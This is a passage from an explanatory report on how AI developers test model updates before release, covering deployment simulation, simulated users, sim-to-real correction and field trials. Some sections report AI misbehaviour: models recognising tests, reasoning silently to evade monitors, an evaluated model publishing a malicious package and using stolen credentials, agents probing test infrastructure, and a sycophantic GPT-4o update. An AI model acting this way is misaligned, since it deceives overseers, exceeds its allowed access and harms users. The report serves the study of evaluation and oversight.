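The real rates also changed while the model stayed the same. In a typical category, the rate varied more over the weeks of a single deployment than it changed from one version to the next, although the largest changes came with new versions. This is partly because OpenAI adjusted the service during each deployment, for example by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. The conversations also change with the seasons, the news and new tools. The data do not show how much each of these factors contributed.

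This makes the current version's rate an unsteady benchmark. A candidate may look worse than the current version's three-month average only because the tester sampled the candidate's conversations from a bad week. Running both versions on the same conversations is safer. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods, and they now think the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

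### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs and contact other services. Testers can rarely restore all those outside systems to their state during the original session. If they connected an untested candidate to the live systems instead, it could leak data or delete files during the test.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model generate the tools' responses. On its own, that model produces unconvincing results, so the researchers gave it four aids:

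- The record of the original session. If the candidate issues a command that the old version also issued, it gets the same result. The record also preserves outages and other unexpected errors, which are worth keeping because they often lead to misbehavior.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. Commands that need no outside connection can run there for real.
- A database of tool calls and responses from other sessions, which shows what a given tool's output normally looks like.
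- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look things up without changing them.

Williams and colleagues applied this to about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used GPT-5.4 in Codex, the company's coding agent, and simulated replacing it with GPT-5.5. To measure realism, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. This judge picked it 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four.

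The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, though, and a different judge might notice things this one did not. A convincing response can also be wrong. If the simulator reports that a program passed its tests when it would have failed, the candidate never faces a failure it might have lied about. Stronger evidence is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at about the same rates in the simulator as in real sessions. GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

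The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had a complete copy of the code. The record of the original session is also less useful when the candidate approaches the task differently from the old version.

### Tests with public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's conversations, but they can run the same procedure on public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish the chats. Williams and colleagues had recent models write new final replies in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 64% of the time, compared with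 50% for guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that WildChat could reveal a fault that did not exist when people wrote the conversations. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate on WildChat as in real use. Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, than for the others. This is unsurprising, since two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

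Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating conversations that probe for serious misbehavior, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether everyday chats reveal something about a model's more dangerous tendencies or Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults. The second possibility would be a problem for anyone who relies on those scores to detect rare and dangerous behavior.

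### Failures too rare to sample

A simulation can find only failures that occur in the conversations it samples. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The same failure would occur about ten times a day in a service that handles 100 million conversations daily. Finding no instances in a test puts an upper limit on the failure rate but does not show that the rate is zero.

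Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling for such failures. It would not help with failures that depend on a new feature. If the candidate is the first version that can send an email, none of the old conversations contain a request to send one. Adversarial testers can write such requests themselves, so deployment simulation does not replace adversarial testing.

### Models that recognize a test

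A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use, and fixed test sets are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the traditional tests, depending on the type, mostly by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. It also labeled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. Its mistakes on real conversations often occurred because the user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

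A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies. The share of cases in which GPT-5.2 wrote that it was probably being evaluated was 1.2% to 26.8% in tests of honesty and rule-following, depending on the group of tests, and 0.018% in real conversations. It reasoned about oversight more generally, for example about what a grader might want, in 62% to 76% of those tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On all these measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

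This is probably the clearest advantage of deployment simulation over fixed tests. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations here. Before a release, the candidate continues conversations that contain another model's replies, and it might detect that they do not sound like its own.

### Graders that read the model's reasoning

To detect many kinds of dishonesty, the grader needs to see the chain of thought. For example, OpenAI defines fabricated facts as information that the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. If a new version presents untrue information as true just as often but stops indicating this in its reasoning, the measured rate falls to zero and the update looks like an improvement.

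In 2025, losing the ability to monitor models was a fairly distant worry. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, found most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable," meaning that someone who reads their reasoning and actions can usually catch misbehavior. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, has since become more pessimistic. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

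凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit was about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested earlier. Recent models are also better at leaving particular steps out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use without being told to.

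The WildChat experiments give a rough idea of how much graders depend on seeing a model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Sheahan and Carroll's version, which covered more models, the overall increase was similarly modest, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Those models had still written out their reasoning, and their replies may have contained traces of it, so a model that reasons silently could be harder to judge.

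### Keeping test environments off the internet

Tests of dangerous abilities are safe only if the candidate cannot reach real systems. AI companies regularly test whether their models can break into computers, often by hiding secret information on a practice machine and telling the model to retrieve it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, disclosed that some of these exercises had been connected to the internet by mistake, although the instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a detailed analysis.

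In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Anthropic's usual pre-release checks had not predicted misbehavior this severe.

The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and in July Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this. For the September analysis, Anthropic reran the model from various points in the record with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased toward conclusions that let it continue.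 One kind of monitor that Anthropic later tried on the record also missed the attack, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

AISI has had similar trouble. A configuration error had made one of its cybersecurity tests impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the test infrastructure. It did no damage. In a separate test, AISI gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and some of them took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run. Anthropic now thinks that test environments need the same security as any other system its models run in. A developer does not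 yet know what a candidate will do, so it should check that the test environment is isolated before the test starts and not rely on telling the model that it is offline.

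## How far simulator results carry over to the real world

Developers may draw three kinds of conclusion from a simulator. The first is a ranking, such as whether the candidate is better than the current version or which of several candidates is best. The second is the direction of a change, for example that the candidate drops fewer objects but takes longer. The third and most demanding is an actual rate, such as success in 85% of attempts.

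A simulator can rank two versions of a model correctly but misestimate how often each succeeds. Suppose a warehouse robot's current version succeeds in 55% of real attempts and the candidate in 65%, while the simulator gives 75% and 85%. The simulator correctly shows a 10-point improvement but overestimates both success rates by 20 points. If the company requires 80% success before release, the candidate would pass in the simulator and fail in the warehouse.

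### Rankings, directions and rates

Robotics researchers check simulators by running the same policies (the models that control a robot) in simulation and on real hardware. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the better of two policies also scored higher in simulation in eight of nine comparisons, but the simulated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 31 percentage points. In *DREAM* (2026), the simulator ranked three policies correctly on both tasks, but five of its six success rates were 7 to 14 points too low. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a learned world model ranked eight variants of a policy accurately but underestimated their success rates.

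Rankings probably carry over because many simulator errors affect every policy alike. If a simulated cup is too slippery, all the policies drop it too often. Other errors affect some policies more than others. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy did better in simulation than on the real robot, but the difference ranged from 9 to 31 points. One policy put an object in a bin in nine of nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter and easier to push away. Comparisons between policies still carried over in that study, but errors that uneven could reverse the order of two policies whose real success rates differed by up to 22 points.

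Simulators are most likely to misrank policies with similar real success rates, and an update's success rate is often close to the current version's. The one ranking mistake in *YUBI-Real2Sim* involved policies with real success rates of 40% and 35%, a difference that may have been due to chance. The simulator gave them 37.5% and 74%, respectively. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared simulated and real rankings of five checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. The rank correlation was 0.60, which corresponds to eight of the ten pairs being in the right order. The policies in the wrong order tended to have similar real success rates.

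Evidence on whether simulators get the direction of a change right is closer to the comparison a developer makes between an old model and its update. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) followed individual policies through training. One policy's success rate at packing toys peaked after 5,000 training steps and had dropped significantly by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. For some other policies, the simulated rates were wrong but still rose and fell with the real ones. OpenAI's deployment simulation likewise predicted the direction of large changes more reliably than exact rates.

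A simulator can also look realistic but give different pass-or-fail results from a real-world test. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the sim-to-real gap in driving tests. Most were attempts to reduce the gap, for example with more lifelike camera images or traffic. Only 61 reported more than one of four types of measurement: sensor data, driving behavior, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) proposes judging robot simulators mainly by whether they preserve rankings and patterns of failure, such as which changes to the scene or the instructions cause failures.

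### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

A developer who needs an actual rate can measure the simulator's error and subtract it. This requires paired trials, in which the same version attempts the same task from the same starting conditions in the simulator and in reality. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method based on this idea.

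Let Y be the robot's real score in some situation and f its score in the simulated copy of that situation. Over all situations,

average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f)

This is true however bad the simulator is, because the f terms cancel. The developer can estimate the average of f from a large number of cheap simulated runs, N, and the average of (Y − f) from a small number of paired trials, n:

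estimate = (sum of f over the N simulated runs) / N + (sum of Y − f over the n paired trials) / n

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. SureSim's main version also includes the simulated scores from the paired trials in the simulator average, which makes slightly better use of the data.

The correction removes the simulator's average error, but the paired trials add uncertainty of their own. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth, is

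√[variance of f / N + variance of (Y − f) / n]

With the real trials alone, the standard error would be √[variance of Y / n]. With enough simulated runs, the first term in the longer formula almost disappears, so the simulator helps if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. A constant error of 20 points would do no harm because the correction would remove it, but errors that vary unpredictably from one trial to the next are much more damaging.

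Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. The developer also tests it in 50 further situations, running each one both in the simulator and on the real robot. It succeeds in 39 of these simulated trials and 33 of the real ones. The real success rate is lower by (39 − 33) / 50 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the robot's real-world success rate is 80% − 12% = 68%.

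The precision of that estimate depends on how often the two results disagreed. They might have disagreed in only eight trials, with seven successes that occurred only in the simulator and one that occurred only in reality. The variance of the differences is then 8/50 − 0.12² = 0.1456, and the standard error is √(0.1456/50 + 0.16/1,000), or about 0.055. With 20 disagreements, 13 one way and seven the other, the estimate is still 68% but much less certain:

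| Method | Standard error | Real trials needed for the same precision without a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator and 50 pairs, 8 disagreements | 0.055 | 73 |
| 50 real trials alone | 0.067 | 50 |
| Simulator and 50 pairs, 20 disagreements | 0.089 | 29 |

With eight disagreements, the simulator is worth about 23 extra robot trials, but with 20, the developer would do better to ignore it. In this example, the simulator stops helping somewhere between 10 and 12 disagreements. More simulated runs would hardly help in either case. With eight disagreements, even an unlimited number would only reduce the standard error from 0.055 to 0.054.

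### How SureSim performed

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. To make the pairs agree more often, they used the same random seed in both settings and averaged each simulated score over slightly different starting positions.

One of the policies had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested whether it could do the same with other objects, using 60 paired objects and up to 700 additional simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated scores was about 0.7. SureSim's 90% confidence interval had an average width of 0.16, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. The researchers estimated that using the simulator reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25%.

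The other policy, π0, is a general-purpose model trained further on seven objects. In a test with four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. The benefit leveled off after about 500 additional simulated runs.

When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the simulator stopped being useful. Its average score was close to the robot's (0.93 versus 0.98), but the correlation between individual scores was −0.05, so it could not predict which objects would cause trouble. Because the differences between real and simulated scores had a higher variance (0.029) than the real scores themselves (0.014), no amount of simulation could make the estimate more precise than the real trials alone. This may often happen with a good candidate, because a robot that almost always succeeds leaves little variation for a simulator to predict.

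The correction also assumes that the additional simulated situations are typical of the real ones. Badithela and colleagues had too few digital copies of real objects, so they took the additional objects from a public library and removed those with no real counterpart. In the π0 test with four positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the additional ones, which suggests the additional ones were harder. Paired trials cannot correct for this difference, because they measure only the simulator's error on the paired objects.

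A related method, control variates, gives the simulator less weight when its results correlate poorly with the real ones. Badithela and colleagues tested this method using one simulator in place of reality, so that they could check the answer, and found that its confidence intervals could become less reliable as the number of simulated runs grew. They also tested a cautious form of SureSim that combines its interval with one from the real trials alone. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar calibration step in a robot benchmark, using a small number of paired trials. Sequential testing, in which the developer stops as soon as the evidence is clear enough, can reduce the number of real trials further.

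### Simulated users and real people

The performance of chatbots and customer-service agents depends on how people respond to them, so developers often test them with another language model playing the user. In a randomized study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 participants descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it. Some participants used one of three language models, while a control group used any source they liked. When tested without users, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Tests with simulated patients did not predict the participants' poor results.

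*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares real and simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a widely used benchmark. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models played the same airline and shop customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It had a higher success rate with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

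The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real people. They tended to provide all the relevant details at once and rarely got angry when the agent made a mistake. Only 1% of messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators, were short, compared with 29% of people's. About half of GPT-4o's messages contained polite language, compared with 15% of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers told one simulator to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more human, but overall it resembled people less, and its results were further from theirs.

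*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that the result can depend on which model plays the user. The same agent succeeded in 67% of τ-bench's shopping tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from never completed with simulated users to always completed. The average success rate with simulated users was therefore 50% by design, and the rate with American participants was 45%.

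That gap is small only because large errors canceled out. Americans succeeded in 31% of attempts at the tasks where simulated users had always failed, and in 39% at those where simulated users had succeeded 60% of the time. Chance probably explains part of the first difference. The researchers had graded each task's difficulty on five simulated attempts, and simulated users would fail all five about a third of the time on a task with a true success rate of 20%.

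The simulated results were also less accurate for some groups than for others. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's average error across difficulty levels was 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second. An update that made the agent worse at understanding one dialect could easily pass a test whose simulated customers all write in the other.

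Simulated users can also mislead developers about what needs fixing. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the failures with simulated users but only 24% of those with people. Most failures with people were due to the user, who might have misunderstood the task or left something out. Developers who worked only from the simulated failures might never improve how the agent handles an incomplete request.

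These studies mostly measure rates, and each used a single main agent. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately simulators rank different agents. Six simulators replayed 351 sessions in which real people had worked with an agent to make things such as web apps and designs. Each simulator ranked nine agents, and the researchers compared the results with a ranking based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. The most accurate simulator had a rank correlation of 0.67, which means it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. It was only fourth best at reproducing users' overall behavior. The simulator that was best at that ordered about 26 pairs correctly, so behaving more like real users did not guarantee a more accurate ranking.

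One replay shows how a ranking can go wrong. A user had asked for a complete package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. One agent delivered image files, and the other gave only instructions for generating them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect."

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also planted ten faults in a simulator to see whether existing methods of checking simulators would detect them. The four sets of checks they tried caught at most six, and none detected when the simulated user favored a particular agent. The researchers then designed a set that caught all ten, but it could barely detect the favoritism when only a tenth of the conversations contained it. This fault would be especially serious in an update test, because a simulated user that favors the candidate could make it look better than the current version.

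### When the candidate behaves differently

Developers usually build and check a simulator with data from the current version, but a candidate may behave differently enough to make the simulator inaccurate. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen even when the simulator reproduces its training data perfectly.

In the paper's example, an online shop's assistant can recommend either of two items. Customers buy the first item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20% of the time. The current assistant recommends each item half the time, so 50% of its conversations end in a purchase. The developer labels each recorded conversation by its outcome and trains a simulator to play a customer who will or won't buy, depending on the label. To test a new assistant, the developer runs the simulator with each label half the time,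 as in the recorded conversations.

Suppose the new assistant always recommends the first item. Its real success rate would be 80%, but the simulator would still predict 50%, because half the simulated customers are instructed not to buy, whatever the assistant recommends. The label partly records what the old assistant did, even though it looks like a fact about the customer.

The same mistake can be harder to spot when the label describes a personality. A customer whom the old version annoyed may appear in the data as "easily frustrated," and the simulated version of that customer may then complain to a candidate that has done nothing wrong. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues included this fault among those they planted, and it made the simulator's ranking of agents less accurate.

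Tennenholtz and colleagues tested how well simulators imitate people talking to unfamiliar assistants. They collected conversations between people and shopping assistants with different styles, trained simulators on nine of the assistants and tested them on four others. One of those four was extremely terse. Real people wrote an average of 11.7 words per message to it, and 12% showed negative sentiment. A simulator built the standard way wrote 25.4 words per message and showed negative sentiment 27% of the time. Across all four assistants, the total length of its messages varied more between conversations than real people's did, and the gap grew with each exchange. In conversations of six or more turns, the variance was about seven times that of real people.

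The researchers propose three remedies:

- Describe the simulated user only by things that were true before the conversation, such as the person's goal or knowledge of computers.
- Have the simulator update the user's mood and aims at each turn, based only on what has happened so far.
- Give the simulator the new assistant's instructions, so that it can take the assistant's style into account.

A simulator that combined the second and third remedies wrote 11.8 words per message to the terse assistant and showed negative sentiment 12% of the time, almost exactly like real people. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only how the simulated users wrote and doesn't test whether the simulator correctly predicted which assistant would serve people better. The unfamiliar assistants also differed from the others in their instructions, whereas retraining may change a model in ways that no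 instructions describe.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) suggests a way to check a simulator before the candidate has any real users. Recorded sessions with a coding agent show which of its actions users objected to, such as a change they later had it undo. The researchers replay each session with an agent that repeats those actions and with one that avoids them. If the simulated user is realistic, the second agent should get a better result. This tests whether the simulator responds to improvements that past users asked for, but not how it would respond to a new kind of mistake.

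As with simulated traffic, a candidate may have an unfair advantage if developers test it with the same simulated user they trained it with. In a small experiment in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), researchers trained two copies of a model, each with a different simulated user, then tested both copies with both users. Halfway through training, each copy outscored the other when tested with its own training user, by 4 points in one case and 9 in the other. This pattern had disappeared by the end of training. Developers can check for such an advantage by testing the candidate with a simulated user that was not used in its training.

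For robots, the uneven errors in *SO-101 Bench* suggest that a correction measured on one version of a model may not work for the next. Suppose the simulator overestimates the current version's success rate by 9 points, and the developer subtracts 9 from the candidate's simulated rate of 85%. If the simulator actually overestimates the candidate by 31 points, the corrected figure is 76% but the real rate is 54%. The paired trials therefore have to include the candidate itself, so the developer has to run it on real hardware before treating its simulator results as real success rates.

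For chatbots, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject area and includes both easy and hard cases. If the agents rank differently with real people, the developer should not rely on the simulated ranking.

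## Controlled field trials and what they can show

A field trial exposes people to a candidate that may be worse than the current version, so developers usually begin with designs in which it can do little harm. The main designs, in order of rising exposure, are:

| Design | Who bears the risk | What the developer compares | What ends the trial | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Almost nobody | Both versions' outputs, and the right answer if it becomes known | A planned period or number of cases | How people or traffic would react |
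| Use by staff | Employees | The candidate with what staff expect of it | Staff approval or a serious fault | How outsiders use it, and how it copes with heavy demand |
| Human supervisor | The supervisor and the people nearby | How often supervisors step in, and what goes wrong anyway | A planned distance or period, or a serious incident | What would have happened without the intervention |
| Opt-in testers | Volunteers | Volunteers' reports with their experience of the current version | The developer's judgment | How people who don't volunteer would fare |
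| A/B test | Users, often without knowing it | Recorded outcomes in two random groups | A planned sample size or an alarm | Slow harm, and anything nobody measures |

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the candidate receives today's questions or traffic at the real volume and through the real data connections, which a replay of old recordings does not test. The live system stores the candidate's outputs where no user sees them. The developer learns whether the candidate crashes or responds too slowly, and can find the cases where it disagrees with the live version. If the two versions give materially different answers to 300 of 10,000 questions, staff can read those 300 and decide which version was right.

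Shadow running can't show how anyone would react to the candidate, because nobody encounters it. Suppose a car's current software drives over a plastic bag, while the candidate, running in shadow, decides to brake. The car does not brake, so the developer never learns whether the driver behind would have stopped in time. The candidate's next input also does not reflect its decision, because the car has not slowed down, as in open-loop replay. A shadow test of a customer-service model has the same limits after the first reply, because the customer is answering the current version.

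These limits matter least when the right answer does not depend on the candidate's output and becomes known later anyway. A diagnosis often meets both conditions. Medical researchers call shadow running a silent trial.

### Silent trials in medicine

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage that would need surgery. On images held back from the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen blocked kidney higher than a randomly chosen unblocked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on new patients and hid its predictions from the doctors. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model classed all 523 kidneys as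 blocked.

The new patients were younger, and a larger share of their blocked kidneys were on the right side. The researchers therefore gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, but the AUROC rose only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, which was JPEG for the original images and PNG for the new ones. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. Tests on the original data could not have revealed this fault, because those images were all in the format the model was trained on.

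The researchers then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran another silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which the AUROC was 0.91. They needed new patients because they had used the earlier ones to make the repairs.

Hiding the predictions also keeps them from influencing the outcomes used to judge the model. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as blocked if the patient eventually had surgery for it. Surgeons who saw the predictions might have operated because of them, which would have made the model seem more accurate than it was. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital similarly hid a model's length-of-stay forecasts for 1,052 admissions over six months. A doctor who saw a five-day forecast might have planned to discharge the patient on day five.

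But a silent trial cannot show whether clinicians would use the model well. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation in which radiologists never saw the software's outputs. This removed the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it, but also made that bias impossible to measure. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends studying automation bias, overrides and effects on workflow in later trials, when clinicians can see the predictions.

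*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 studies published between 2015 and 2025. The great majority reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true for the patients. Silent trials have no formal guidelines, a gap that Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, calls "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

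### Trials by staff

Employees are often the first people to use a candidate model. They know they are taking a risk, and they can describe problems that nobody thought to measure. At OpenAI, experienced model designers talk to each new model. The company informally calls these sessions "vibe checks," and they depend partly on the testers' judgment and taste.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes what staff testing found and missed at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda had built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit and show a green, yellow or red light, with red for serious concerns. Before the launch, Penda's clinical and IT teams tried to make the tool fail. They found that dismissing a red alert could make the tool check notes the clinician was still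 writing, which triggered another red alert and repeated the cycle. Engineers fixed this before any patient was involved.

The staff did not discover that the tool became much slower when many clinicians used it at once, because a small team cannot create that much demand. Penda learned about the slowdown after the launch by watching clinicians at work, and rewrote the code so that responses took less than three seconds on average. A small team also knows the product better than most users do, and may be testing a different build from the one the public will get.

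### Trials with a human supervisor

In a supervised trial, the candidate acts in the real world while a trained person, such as the operator of a self-driving car, watches and can take over. The operator shares the risk with pedestrians and other drivers, who have not agreed to take part. The developer usually records how often operators take over and what goes wrong despite their supervision.

When an operator takes over, the developer can't see what the candidate would have done next. It might have hit a cyclist, or it might have braked half a second later. Operators intervene when they expect trouble, so these gaps in the record occur at the moments that matter most. Simulations like Waymo's can only estimate what would have happened.

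The number of takeovers is a poor substitute for the missing outcomes. Waymo's simulations showed that very few takeovers prevent a contact. Suppose the current version needs 1,000 takeovers per million miles and the candidate needs 800. If one takeover in 1,000 prevents a contact, takeovers would prevent an expected 1 contact per million miles with the current version and 0.8 with the candidate. This comparison also assumes that operators treat both versions alike. If they have heard that the candidate is better, they may wait longer before intervening, which would reduce the number of takeovers even if the candidate drives no better.

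### Volunteers and random samples of users

In an opt-in trial, the developer gives the candidate to users who ask for it. These users have accepted the risk, and they can explain what they dislike. But people who volunteer to test unfinished software are likely to be enthusiasts, and may use it differently from other users. They also know they have a new version, which can affect how they judge it.

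An A/B test reduces the first problem by assigning users to versions at random. It also reduces the second if users don't know which version they have. The two groups should be alike on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the version is the likely cause. People read and act on the candidate's outputs, so the test captures reactions that shadow running misses. The developer normally stops the test at a planned sample size, or earlier if a measure such as the complaint rate gets clearly worse.

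The developer still sees only what it records. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies users prefer, and patterns of use. If a tenant asks about a rental contract, gives a confident but wrong answer a thumbs-up, and loses the deposit three months later, the conversation counts as a success in the A/B test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the year after it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For the April 2025 update, it changed how it scored the model's replies during training. OpenAI combines several scores, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like a reply, and it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the combined changes weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

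The candidate went through four kinds of review:

- **Offline evaluations** tested mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results were generally good.
- **Safety evaluations** dealt mostly with malicious users, and also with high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had some tests for fabrication and deception too, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.
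- **Vibe checks** made some of the expert testers uneasy. They said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.
- **A small A/B test** suggested that users liked the candidate.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation quoted in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the A/B test included several candidates. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

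Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the *Times* investigation, says that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI weighed good test results against the unease of a few experts and launched the update. It began the rollback three days after the release reached all users.

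The A/B test was unlikely to catch the model's flattery, because flattery can improve every metric the test used. People who enjoy being flattered may give the reply a thumbs-up and come back the next day. OpenAI had also trained the update on thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings in the trial may have shown mainly that the training had worked. Any harm would come later, for example after someone acted on an impulsive plan that the model had praised. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

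Daily return is a particularly poor measure of whether a chatbot is good for people. A person who talks to a chatbot every day because it confirms their delusions would count in an A/B test as a satisfied user. The Decoder reports that the *Times* identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. The report does not attribute all these cases to the April update, and the version that OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy too.

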